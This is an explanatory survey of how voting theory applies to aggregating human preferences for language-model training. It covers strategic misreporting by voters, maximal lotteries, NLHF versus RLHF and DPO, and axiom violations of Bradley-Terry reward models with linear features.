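Kemeny's rule returns d, a, b, c, which reverses four of the six pairs in person 4's true ranking. If person 4 falsely reports c, b, d, a, three rankings tie for best. A tie-break that favours c then selects c, d, a, b, which reverses only three pairs in the true ranking. For any other tie-breaking order, relabelling the options creates the same opportunity to gain by misreporting.

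This theorem is not by itself a reason to prefer Borda. Lederer also proves that no rule can satisfy PO, treat all voters alike and be strategyproof when there are four options and the number of voters is a multiple of four, or when there are five or more options and the number of voters is even. This result covers almost every rule anyone would use, so the useful comparison is how much a voter can gain by lying under each rule.

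*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the number of extra copies of a person's honest vote needed to always do at least as well for that person as their best lie. Under Borda's rule with m options, the answer is m − 2, however many people vote. In the five-person colour profile, red leads blue by 7 to 6. If one of blue's three supporters falsely ranks red last, the two colours tie at 6. If that person votes honestly and a friend adds the same ranking, the colours tie at 8, so one extra honest vote does as well as the lie.

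Under rules that follow majorities, one voter's lie can achieve more than dozens of extra honest voters with the same preferences. Suppose one person ranks a, b, c; fifty rank b, c, a; and fifty rank c, a, b. Under minimax, b and c tie because each has a worst defeat of only one vote. Suppose the tie-break favours c. If the first person lies and reports b, a, c, then b beats both a and c by 51 to 50 and becomes the Condorcet winner. If the first person recruits honest voters who also rank a, b, c, each recruit worsens b's and c's defeats by one vote, so c keeps winning until the fiftieth recruit puts a ahead.

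Berker and colleagues prove that a lie can be worth at least (n − 1)/2 honest votes under every Condorcet-consistent rule that treats all n voters alike. The bound rises to n − 2 for those that also treat all options alike and use only the winner of each pairwise contest, such as Copeland's. With ten options and 1,001 voters, a lie can be worth 8 honest votes under Borda, at least 500 under any Condorcet-consistent rule and at least 999 under Copeland's. They also prove that, with m options, no rule that treats voters alike and lets every option win for some set of votes can keep the value of a lie below m − 2 honest votes for electorates of every size.

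Borda does better on these figures when voters greatly outnumber options, as in a political election or a poll of users about a few policies. Language-model data often has far more options than voters. If five annotators rank a hundred answers, Borda's limit is 98 votes. Under any Condorcet-consistent rule the limit is 4, because four copies of one person's ranking, added to the original, outvote the other four people.

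Lederer's own measure of the gains from lying also favors Kemeny's rule over Borda. It compares how many pairs of options the output ranks in a person's true order after their best lie and after an honest report. With ten options, the most a lie can multiply that number by under Kemeny's rule is between 35 and 45. Under Borda there is no limit, because an honest person can end up with every pair reversed and still improve on that by lying. The two measures disagree partly because one concerns the winner and the other the whole ranking. Both describe worst cases, in which the liar knows how everyone else has voted.

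### What randomising repairs

The maximal lottery avoids both Moulin's theorem and the conflict over reinforcement, at least in some form.

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) gives a short proof that maximal lotteries satisfy participation. Let p be a maximal lottery when a given person votes and q a maximal lottery when they don't. In expected majority margin, p at least breaks even against q when that person's vote is counted, and q at least breaks even against p when it isn't. The two situations differ only by that vote, so the person must be at least as likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q as the reverse. The paper also proves that a Condorcet-consistent rule must return maximal lotteries if it has this property for groups as well as individuals and if copying the whole electorate never changes its result.

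This guarantee covers how often a person does better, not by how much. Someone who cares intensely about avoiding one option could still prefer the lottery that results when they don't vote. Brandt, Geist and Peters proved that with four or more options and 12 or more voters, no Condorcet-consistent lottery rule can provide a stronger guarantee that holds for every possible strength of preference.

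When a rule returns lotteries, reinforcement applies only if both groups choose the same lottery. This removes the contradiction in Condorcet's 81-voter example. Among the 33 voters in the cycles, all three candidates tie, and the other 48 choose B. If a rule returns sets of winners, B is in both sets, so reinforcement requires B to win overall. A maximal lottery gives each candidate a one-third chance in the first group and makes B certain in the second. Because these lotteries differ, reinforcement allows A to win when the groups combine.

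*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) connects this result with those for Borda and Kemeny by observing that all three rules maximise a total score. Borda scores options, Kemeny scores rankings and the third rule scores lotteries.

Brandl and Brandt call this version of reinforcement population-consistency. A condition on clones, composition-consistency, completes their characterisation of maximal lotteries. It requires the rule to divide probability between groups of clones as if each group were one option, and then to divide each group's share as if its members were the only options. In the nine-voter profile, c has probability 3/9. If three clones that form an evenly balanced cycle replace c, each clone gets 1/9, and a and b keep their probabilities.

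Their theorem that only the maximal lottery satisfies both axioms also assumes some milder conditions, such as that copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result and that one extra voter can always break a tie between lotteries. Both axioms are necessary. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but mishandles clones, while a maximal lottery computed from the cubes of the margins handles clones properly but violates population-consistency. No deterministic rule that meets the milder conditions can satisfy both axioms.

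Condorcet consistency follows from the theorem's axioms without being one of them, so someone who cares only about pooled data and duplicate answers, and is willing to randomise, ends up with a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner. The theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible options, which suits a language model better than an election with a fixed list of candidates. When the supply is finite, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

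Population-consistency is still a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it applies only when both groups produce the same probabilities, and groups with cycles rarely do. In the example of the two offices, the maximal lottery chooses a with probability 5/9 in the first office and 1 in the second. After pooling, it chooses c with certainty, which would hardly reassure an employee who found the original result strange.

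Randomising does not stop people from gaining by lying. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give an example with five people. Two rank *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank *b*, *c*, *a*; and one ranks *c*, *a*, *b*. The maximal lottery picks *a* with probability 3/5 and *b* and *c* with probability 1/5 each. If one of the people who rank *b*, *c*, *a* falsely reports *c*, *a*, *b*, the probability of *c* rises to 3/5 and that of *a* falls to 1/5, while *b* stays at 1/5. The lie moves 2/5 of the probability from that person's last choice to their second, which is an improvement however strong or weak their preferences are.

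Brandt and colleagues assume that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better outcome. They prove that with at least four options and any odd number of voters from five upwards, every Condorcet-consistent lottery rule can sometimes be manipulated by a voter who lies to get a lottery they prefer. The maximal lottery offers partial protection, because no one can manipulate it in this way when an honest vote produces a Condorcet winner. This may be enough for a designer who expects few cycles.

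Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and selects their first choice, fully protects against false reports. A false first choice matters only if the person who reported it is drawn, and then it hurts them. But if three people out of five rank a first and the other two rank it second, random dictatorship still selects something else two times in five, even though a is the majority's favourite and nobody's last choice.

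## How can a model be trained to satisfy the Condorcet criterion?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model so that no rival model beats it in pairwise comparison. In an idealised setting, the trained model is a maximal lottery, the random rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one. In real training, a different response can win for any of three reasons: training penalises drifting from the base model, relies on estimated preferences and samples only a few of the possible responses.

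Dropping the reward model is not enough to satisfy the Condorcet criterion. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. But it uses the Bradley-Terry loss and treats how much training has raised a response's probability as its score. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) explains that DPO therefore orders responses by Borda score if people give complete rankings and the base model gives every response the same probability.

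### The best worst-case win rate

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't have to place the responses on one scale.

The win rate of a policy π against a rival π′ is the chance that a random person prefers π's response:

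P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summing over all pairs of responses.

Two identical responses count as half a win each. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For one prompt with finitely many responses, the solutions are exactly the maximal lotteries. Let m(y, y′) be the majority margin divided by the number of people, so that P(y ≻ y′) = ½ + ½ m(y, y′). Since each policy's probabilities sum to 1, its win rate against another policy is ½ plus half its expected margin. A policy therefore wins at least half the time against every other policy exactly when its expected margin is never negative, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. No policy can guarantee more than half, because the other policy could be identical.

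Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove a version of the result that allows for indifference, counting an indifferent person as half a vote for each response. Requiring annotators to choose has the same effect if they pick at random when indifferent, but not if they tend to pick the response shown first.

### Changing the opponent

Language models have too many possible responses for linear programming, so engineers approximate the solution by self-play. The current policy π generates several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average win rate against the others. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher rewards more likely, and the next round uses the updated policy. In an idealised version, each round multiplies the probability of response y by exp(η P(y ≻ π)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

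Bradley-Terry rewards also follow the average win rate, but against a fixed pool of responses. In the five-person colour profile, red has a higher win rate than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the opponents. If each colour starts with a third, red is ahead. Under self-play, green's share falls because it keeps losing. Once that share drops below a fifth, blue has the higher win rate and eventually takes almost all the probability. With a fixed pool, green would continue to raise red's win rate relative to blue's throughout training.

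When majority preferences form a cycle, self-play may not converge. With Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences, green gains an advantage when the policy mostly answers red, blue gains one when it mostly answers green, and red gains one when it mostly answers blue. The policy can keep circling the maximal lottery, although its average over many rounds approaches that lottery.

The main methods differ in how they choose the opponent and handle this circling:

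- Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues (2024), uses the rewards just described. In theory, its output is an equal mixture of the policies from every round.
- Nash-MD, from the original NLHF work, adds a penalty for leaving the base policy and uses a blend of the current and base policies as the opponent. If each response can have its own probability, the last policy converges without averaging, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game.
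- Online IPO, by Calandriello and colleagues (2024), replaces reinforcement learning with a regression on pairs of responses from the current policy. Holliday and colleagues show that the offline version, which uses a fixed set of pairs, raises each response's probability according to its Borda score.
- Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) tie each update to earlier versions of the policy.
- *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) makes the players sensitive to risk.

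*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) extends the game to institutions that can't pool their data but can observe one another's models. If each model competes against its neighbours' current policies and is penalised for diverging from them, the models' joint policy, averaged over rounds, is approximately a maximal lottery. However, the votes are weighted unequally. A model counts for more if other widely observed models observe it, or if its penalty is weaker. A response that would win if every institution counted equally can therefore lose.

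### The "Jackpot!" experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to name its favourite colour from a list. For each imaginary population, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and a random person from that population. They trained one copy of the model by standard RLHF and another by SPO, both with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

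| Population | Standard RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| The same people without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle | Green, always | About a third each |

The first two rows match the theory well. Each pair of colours received about 680 comparisons, so sampling error was very unlikely to reverse blue's 60 percent majority over red. In these rows, adding green changed the RLHF model's answer but not the SPO model's.

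The cycle is a weaker test because the steps taken to keep the SPO model exploring also push it towards equal probabilities, which are the maximal lottery for this profile. The researchers rewarded the model for varied output and made 10 percent of each batch a uniform sample of the three colours. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the nine-voter profile, would have distinguished the effect of these steps from SPO finding the maximal lottery. RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary. All three colours have the same Borda score, so without a penalty a small accident in the data can decide between them.

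The setting also strongly favours SPO. It has only three responses, each a single word, and SPO took its win rates directly from the data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model.

Earlier NLHF research used real text. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe two studies that trained the language model T5X-Large to write summaries, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline in one study, and Online IPO did so in the other. These results show that the methods work on longer outputs, but a higher average win rate against one baseline doesn't show that a model chooses Condorcet winners. Holliday and colleagues made the largest direct comparison with the voting theory, training hundreds of small adapters on real preference profiles. They used a penalty, so their results appear below, after the discussion of its effects.

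### An urn that finds the lottery

Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, found a way to reach a maximal lottery without a preference model or even a record of the votes. It uses an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each option:

1. Fill the urn with balls of random colours.
2. Draw two balls and ask a randomly chosen person which of the two options they prefer.
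3. Recolour the losing ball to match the winner, and put both back.
4. Occasionally, give a random ball a random colour.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If s(x) is option x's share of a large urn, the expected change in its number of balls from one comparison is

2 s(x) Σ s(y) m(x, y), summing over every option y.

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival, so its share tends to grow until it fills nearly the whole urn.

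In the nine-voter profile, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Starting from equal shares, c loses a ball about every ten comparisons, while a and b each gain one about every twenty. As c becomes rare, b starts to lose more balls to a than it gains from c. Then c recovers because b, its strongest opponent, has become rarer. All three expected changes are zero when the shares of a, b and c are 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, which is the maximal lottery. Random recolouring keeps chance losses from permanently eliminating a colour.

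According to Heymann, the average composition of the urn and the distribution of winning balls both converge to a maximal lottery under some technical conditions. Each person answers one simple question at a time, and the questions soon concentrate on options that are still competitive. This could save a lot of annotation when there are many poor options.

### One urn for many kinds of user

A single urn gives everyone the same lottery. Heymann's Adaptive Preference Aggregation instead uses a neural network that takes a user's embedding and outputs the number of balls of each colour, so every embedding has its own urn.

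The method borrows from neural replicator dynamics (Hennes et al., 2020). Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology, where they describe how a species' share of a population grows when the species does better than average. The urn follows the same equation on average. Hennes and colleagues calculate the equation's next step and train a network towards it, so they don't need to store a separate share for every case.

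In Heymann's version, the system picks a user at random, reads the urn for that user's embedding, draws two options with probability proportional to their number of balls, and asks the user to choose between them. The target is the same urn with one ball added for the winner and one removed for the loser, with no count below zero. A gradient step moves the network's output towards the target, and occasional random changes serve as recolouring. The embeddings share a network, so one user's answer also affects the urns of similar users.

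Training again maximizes the worst-case win rate, but the rival policy also receives the embedding. The rival can therefore be optimized against each group separately, so the solution is a maximal lottery for each group. A recommender trained this way should give each group its own Condorcet winner, even when the whole population has a different one.

Heymann tested the method on artificial users and options, represented as points on a plane. Users preferred whichever option was closer, and the system knew only which square of a grid each user was in. When preferences formed a cycle, the urns kept oscillating, so Heymann trained a second network to predict their average. In the five results Heymann lists, this network's win rate was 50 percent against the exact maximal lottery for each square and 62 to 78 percent against Borda winners.

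A 50 percent win rate against the exact maximal lottery does not show that a policy has learned the lottery. In the nine-voter profile, a policy that always picks c also has a 50 percent win rate against it, although seven of the nine people prefer b to c. A better test would find the policy's lowest win rate against any option. The result against Borda is also hard to interpret, because Heymann computed Borda winners both for the whole population and for each square, and it is unclear from the table which were used. If everyone received the same Borda winner, some of the policy's advantage over Borda came from personalisation.

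Heymann's mathematical model covers both recommenders and language models, but the network has one output per option, which could suit a recommender with a short catalogue. A language model would need a network that generates responses, which Heymann suggests but doesn't test. Heymann also notes that companies often judge recommenders by short-term engagement, and that a system with the best worst-case win rate may not do best on that measure.

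### The pull of the base model

In practice, NLHF penalises both players for leaving the base policy. The solution satisfies

π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. This resembles the RLHF formula, with 1/τ in place of β and the win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward. If the base model names each colour a third of the time, the five-person profile gives:

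| τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 83% | 3% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

Blue leads when τ is below about 0.43. At τ = 0.1, blue has 64 percent, whereas RLHF with the same penalty strength gave red 95 percent.

A less balanced base model can keep the Condorcet winner from becoming the most likely response. With only two responses, training multiplies the odds of the first by exp((p − ½)/τ), where p is the share of people who prefer it. At τ = 0.01, a 60 percent majority multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which is too little if the other response starts out a million times as likely under the base model. For any positive τ, some base model favours the minority's response strongly enough to keep it ahead, so penalised NLHF isn't Condorcet-consistent.

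Its equilibrium does have a weaker guarantee. Write D(π) for the penalty's measure of how far π has drifted from the base policy, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At the equilibrium, for any rival μ,

P(π ≻ μ) ≥ ½ + τ (D(π) − D(μ)).

So no policy that stays as close to the base model as π does can beat π. Halpern and colleagues report a welfare guarantee for NLHF that uses the same kind of comparison.

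For a rival that always gives one response y, D(μ) is log(1/π_base(y)). According to Holliday and colleagues, the original NLHF experiments reported results at τ = 0.008. At that setting, a response with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰ could beat the trained policy by up to 68 percent to 32. There is no guarantee for responses with a base probability below about 10⁻²⁷. A response of 100 tokens, or word fragments, is less likely than that if the base model gives each token a probability of one half.

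The guarantee is more useful for kinds of answer than for exact wordings. If gentle answers, in any wording, make up 1 percent of the base model's output, a rival that gives only gentle answers could have a D of log 100, or 4.6. At τ = 0.008, this rival could beat the trained policy by at most about 54 percent to 46.

The base model also brings in other people's preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship among the people who wrote its training text, with more weight for those who wrote more. The penalty therefore gives those writers some influence over the result, alongside the annotators.

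### Which axioms survive the penalty

The penalty makes the output less sensitive to small changes in people's preferences. Without it, the output can switch completely when two people in a thousand change sides. With it, at τ = 0.01, a lead of 501 to 499 changes the odds between two responses by only about 10 percent.

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that such penalties improve the axiomatic properties of the maximal lottery, but that Borda's rule still fails important axioms when a penalty is added. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists the properties that Korkmaz proved for the penalised equilibrium: IIA, consistency between groups, a modified form of PO and approximate resistance to false reports. These results depend on the type of penalty.

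Two of these properties follow from the formula. If two groups have the same equilibrium, pooling them averages their win rates, so the equilibrium stays the same. If everyone ranks x above y, x has the higher win rate against any policy, so training raises x's probability relative to y's. The trained model may still produce y more often if the base model strongly favoured y. The result on IIA can't refer to Luce's version, because adding green changes the ratio of blue's probability to red's from 2.7 to 2.1 at τ = 0.1.

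Holliday and colleagues studied other axioms and found more problems. One of these axioms is monotonicity, which requires that an option's probability not fall when a voter moves it up their ranking. The maximal lottery itself violates monotonicity. Suppose two people with opposite rankings, a, b, c and c, b, a, join the nine-voter profile. Their votes cancel, so a keeps its probability of 5/9. If the second person then moves a above b, a's probability falls to 5/11. The change makes b less likely, which helps c, and c beats a.

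With complete rankings, penalised NLHF satisfies monotonicity for every profile and base model only if τ is at least 1/8. If people may leave some pairs uncompared, the threshold is 3/8. Both penalties are much stronger than those in the original NLHF experiments, which tried values from 0.005 to 0.02. With two responses and τ = 1/8, a 60 percent majority only slightly more than doubles the base model's odds of giving the preferred response, and a unanimous preference multiplies them by only 55. A designer therefore can't guarantee monotonicity without letting the base model override many majorities.

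Holliday and colleagues measured how often the problem arises in 1,399 profiles from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people rank four responses. They took the base probabilities from three language models. At τ = 0.01, between 0.4 and 1 percent of profiles had a violation that changed a probability by at least one percentage point. Among profiles in which one person's change of ranking could move a probability that much, 3 to 7 percent had such a violation. In one case, a single person moved a response up and its probability fell from 59 to 45 percent. At τ = 0.05 or above, they found no violations of one percentage point or more.

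NLHF also violates "positive involvement" at every penalty strength, meaning that a response can become less likely when a new person ranks it first. This doesn't contradict the participation guarantee for maximal lotteries, which compares whole lotteries rather than the probability of a single response. DPO violates positive involvement too. Among the profiles that one person's presence could affect, violations of this axiom or its counterpart for responses ranked last were more common under DPO's usual setting than under NLHF at τ = 0.01.

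The most practical problem is that the result can depend on the order of training. Suppose engineers train on one group's preferences, use the result as the new base model and then train on a second group's. DPO's ideal solution is the same in either order, but NLHF's can differ because each response's win rate depends on the policy it competes against. For one CoVal prompt, the two orders put nearly all the probability on different responses. At τ = 0.01, at least 18 to 21 percent of all profiles could be split into two groups whose training order changed the result by at least one percentage point. The median change among these profiles was at least 35 percentage points. An engineer who has both datasets can avoid this problem by pooling them and training once.

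### From the equilibrium to a trained model

Holliday and colleagues then tested whether training reaches the equilibrium in practice. They used Nash-MD with τ = 0.01 to train 715 adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on one CoVal profile. Most results were close to the theoretical equilibrium, but some were far from it. In the worst cases, the equilibrium gave nearly all the probability to a response that had strong support but was extremely unlikely under the base model. Training instead moved the probability to a response that the base model made more likely, and changing the training settings did not fix this. DPO matched its own theoretical solution much more closely.

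The likely cause is sampling, because self-play can reward a response only if the policy generates it, and a response with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰ will almost never appear. Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoided this problem by including all three colours in every batch, but open-ended text has too many possible responses to include them all. Engineers could add good responses from other sources, but they can still miss a Condorcet winner if nobody thinks to add it.

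If the preference model's estimate for every pair is within ε of the true share, an exact solution to the estimated game has a true win rate of at least ½ − ε against any rival. This guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows, but the chosen response can change abruptly. If 51 percent of people prefer x to y and the model estimates 49 percent, the unpenalised solution picks y every time. Even with 680 comparisons of that pair, as in the colour experiments, y would win a majority of the sample about 30 percent of the time. With a penalty of τ = 0.01, the same error changes the odds of picking y by a factor of about 7.

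NLHF also averages win rates over many prompts. This does no harm if the policy's answers to each prompt can vary independently, since the best policy then uses a maximal lottery for each prompt. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its answers to one prompt can change its answers to others. As an extreme case, suppose a model must be either blunt or gentle throughout. On 70 percent of prompts, 55 percent of people prefer blunt answers, and on the other 30 percent, 90 percent of people prefer gentle ones. Gentle answers win 58.5 percent of comparisons overall, so NLHF selects the gentle model, even though most people prefer blunt answers on 70 percent of prompts.

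### Would people accept a random answer?

An open-ended prompt has so many possible responses that there may rarely be one that beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that majority rule can still be useful, because there is always a "Smith set", the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. If someone asks for a summary of the French Revolution, many good ones could belong to this set without any being the Condorcet winner. A maximal lottery chooses only from the Smith set, so randomising among such summaries should bother few users.

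Randomness is harder to accept when the responses give conflicting advice. In the nine-voter profile, one user in nine would receive b, although six of the nine voters prefer a to b. Someone who asked twice could get two different recommendations. The lottery does well on average, but in a cycle like this one, whichever option it draws, a majority would prefer another.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Heymann, and Holliday and colleagues all measured probabilities or win rates, but none asked users how they felt about random answers. People's tolerance for some variation in a chatbot's wording is weak evidence that they would tolerate variation in its medical or financial advice. A service could draw an answer once for each user and keep it, so that nobody sees the advice change, but two users who compared answers could still find that they had been told different things.

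## Do the guarantees survive when rewards must be computed from features?

The link between Bradley-Terry and Borda assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from the text with one shared set of parameters, so training that raises one response's score also changes others. Under this restriction, Bradley-Terry can violate even Pareto optimality (PO), and there may be no permitted reward function that ranks the Condorcet winner first.

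### Rewards as weighted sums

Ge and colleagues study the simplest restriction of this kind, which they call linear social choice. Each option a has a fixed list of d numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + θ₂x₂(a) + … + θ_d x_d(a).

Training sets only the weights θ. For some reward models, engineers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use its remaining outputs for each text as features, and train one new layer on the comparisons. Ge and colleagues assume that each person also ranks the options by a weighted sum of these features, using private weights.

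A linear reward can produce only some rankings. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, options a, b and c have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight gives the ranking c, b, a and a negative one gives a, b, c. The other four rankings are impossible, so b can never come first. More features allow more rankings, and d features are enough for every ranking of d + 1 options if no three options lie on a line, no four in a plane and so on. With more than d + 1 options, some rankings are always impossible.

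The missing ranking may be the one the majority wants. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features and seven options. Six options have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and a balanced option has ¼ on all three. Three people each put almost all their weight on a different feature and a small positive weight on the other two. Each ranks the option with a 1 on their favourite feature first and the balanced option second, so the balanced option beats every other option by at least 2 to 1.

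No linear reward can put this Condorcet winner first. For example, if the largest weight is 0.8 in size, one of the six extreme options has a reward of 0.8, while the balanced option has at most 0.6. So no rule that outputs a linear reward can be fully Condorcet-consistent. The winner it fails to rank first here is a compromise, and people often value Condorcet's test because it selects such options. Ge and colleagues therefore apply PMC only when a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking. Majority consistency needs no such restriction, because anyone who ranks an option first has weights that put it first.

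### How a unanimous preference gets lost

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward by minimising a convex loss violates both PO and PMC on some profiles. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and most other common losses. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the published proof but note that it can be corrected. More data would not help, since the theorem already assumes complete rankings from everyone. When each option can have its own freely fitted score, Bradley-Terry satisfies PO but still violates PMC, so the features alone cause the PO failure.

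Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with an example of one person and three options. To put numbers on their example, suppose the first feature measures how detailed an answer is and the second how clear it is. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1). The person puts a weight of 0.5 on detail and 1 on clarity, which gives values of 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b. If the reward's squared weights must add up to 1, more weight on clarity leaves less for detail.

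Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far more detailed than the others. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts nearly all the allowed weight on detail, with about 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on clarity. The rewards are 1.00 for a, 0 for b and −0.09 for c, so b ranks above c even though the only person involved prefers c. To rank c above b, the fit would need at least as much weight on clarity as on detail. That would lower the loss on the pair b and c by 0.05 but raise it on the other two pairs by 0.20.

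Without the budget, training could fit all of this person's votes by multiplying their own weights by a large number. When several people disagree, no explicit budget is needed because the disagreement itself limits the weights. A large reward gap on a disputed pair produces a large training loss whichever way it points, because someone voted the other way.

Hollender and Kraiczy note that four options are then enough for a violation. Here is one such case:

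| Option | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 |
| s′ | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Two people put a weight of 1 on detail and 2 on clarity, so they rank p, q, s′, s. The third dislikes detail and ignores clarity, and so ranks s′, s, q, p. All three prefer s′ to s, but the best Bradley-Terry fit puts about 0.33 on detail and 0.21 on clarity, which ranks s′ below s. The third person voted against p and q because they are detailed, but p and q are also clear, so those votes lowered the weight on clarity. The fit also violates PMC, because p, q, s′, s is the majority's ranking and a linear reward can produce it.

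The rewards of s and s′ differ by only 0.001, so policy optimisation at β = 10 would change their odds by about 1 percent, which would hardly affect the output. The violation can be much larger if most of the data concern disputed comparisons. Suppose s′ has features (−1, 1), which leaves all three rankings unchanged, and the data also contain many near-copies of p, q and s. As the number of copies grows, the weights approach 0.47 and 0. The reward of s′ is then about 0.47 below that of s, and training at β = 10 multiplies the odds of s over s′ by about 100.

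Large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous, but Halpern and colleagues still think PO is worth studying because a method that violates it ignores the strongest consensus people can express. Hollender and Kraiczy consider PO most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, a method that violates PO can give a higher reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another.

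### Majority labels restore only PMC

Suppose engineers again replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Ge and colleagues prove that the fitted reward then satisfies PMC whenever a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking. If each option's score could be set independently, fitting to the same labels would give the Copeland rule, which also satisfies PO. With linear rewards, this method fails PO, as does every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

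The proof uses five people and nine options. One option beats each of the other eight by majority but, like the balanced option above, can never come first, so any linear reward puts some rival above it. For each rival, Ge and colleagues construct a profile with the same majority verdicts in which all five people prefer the majority winner to that rival. A rule that receives only the verdicts treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, so it gives the same ranking on all these profiles and violates PO on at least one.

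Using the size of each majority doesn't guarantee PO either. When Kemeny's rule is restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce, it still satisfies PMC but can reverse a unanimous preference.

### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues' own solution adds the unanimous preferences as explicit requirements. They call it "leximax Copeland subject to PO", and it works as follows:

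1. List every pair on which all the people agree, and allow only linear rewards that respect these preferences.
2. Order the options by Copeland score.
3. Go down this order and give first place to the first option that an allowed reward can put there.
4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

Each check is a linear program that looks for weights with r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair in which a is already ranked above b. Requiring a gap of 1 rules out no rankings, because multiplying the weights by a large enough number makes every positive gap at least 1.

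In the seven-option example, the balanced option has the highest Copeland score, but no linear reward can rank it first. The favourite of one of the three people comes first instead, the balanced option comes second, and the remaining options follow that person's ranking. Two of the three people prefer the balanced option to the winner.

The rule satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity (the top option stays first if someone moves it up their ranking). It ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever an allowed reward can do so. But like the ordinary Copeland rule, it violates reinforcement for rankings. The linear version of Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement, but no longer does if a designer requires it to respect unanimous preferences.

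The method assumes that everyone's ranking is linear in the features. At least one reward then respects every unanimous preference, because any person's own weights do. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, the method may be unable to fill even first place. The assumption is hard to test without complete rankings.

The rule needs only the majority verdicts and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample, but unanimity is hard to estimate. If 80 percent of the public prefer one answer, a random panel of five will unanimously prefer it about a third of the time. When different panels judge different pairs, the apparently unanimous preferences may also conflict, and then no linear reward can respect them all.

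For m options, the rule may need m(m + 1)/2 linear programs, which is about 5,000 for 100 options and 2 million for 2,000. The rule also determines only the order of the rewards. Many sets of weights can produce the same order with different gaps between rewards, and policy optimisation depends on those gaps.

### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Bradley-Terry still violates PO and PMC when the reward can be any polynomial up to a fixed degree, rather than only a linear function. This can happen with just two features and three people, two of whom care only about the first feature while the third cares only about the second. Among the options, more of the first feature usually comes with much less of the second.

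Hollender and Kraiczy position the options so that a reward of −x₁ − x₂ gives each option its best possible score, and no other polynomial of the permitted degree does. This reward fits because, along the trade-off, the options that the majority likes have a lower x₁ + x₂. But it also penalises both features, so when a new option has slightly more of both than an existing one, the fitted reward ranks it lower even though all three people prefer it.

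The construction needs more options as the reward becomes more flexible, from 4 for a linear reward to 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result on PO for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. In each case, they fix the model's size first and then construct enough options to make it violate PO. If the list of options is fixed instead, a flexible enough model can give each option its ideal score, and PO holds again.

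### More balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data could protect a linear reward. The difference between two responses' features has a direction and a length. The direction alone determines who prefers which response, but the length affects how much the comparison influences the loss. In the budget example, the two long comparisons outweighed the short one.

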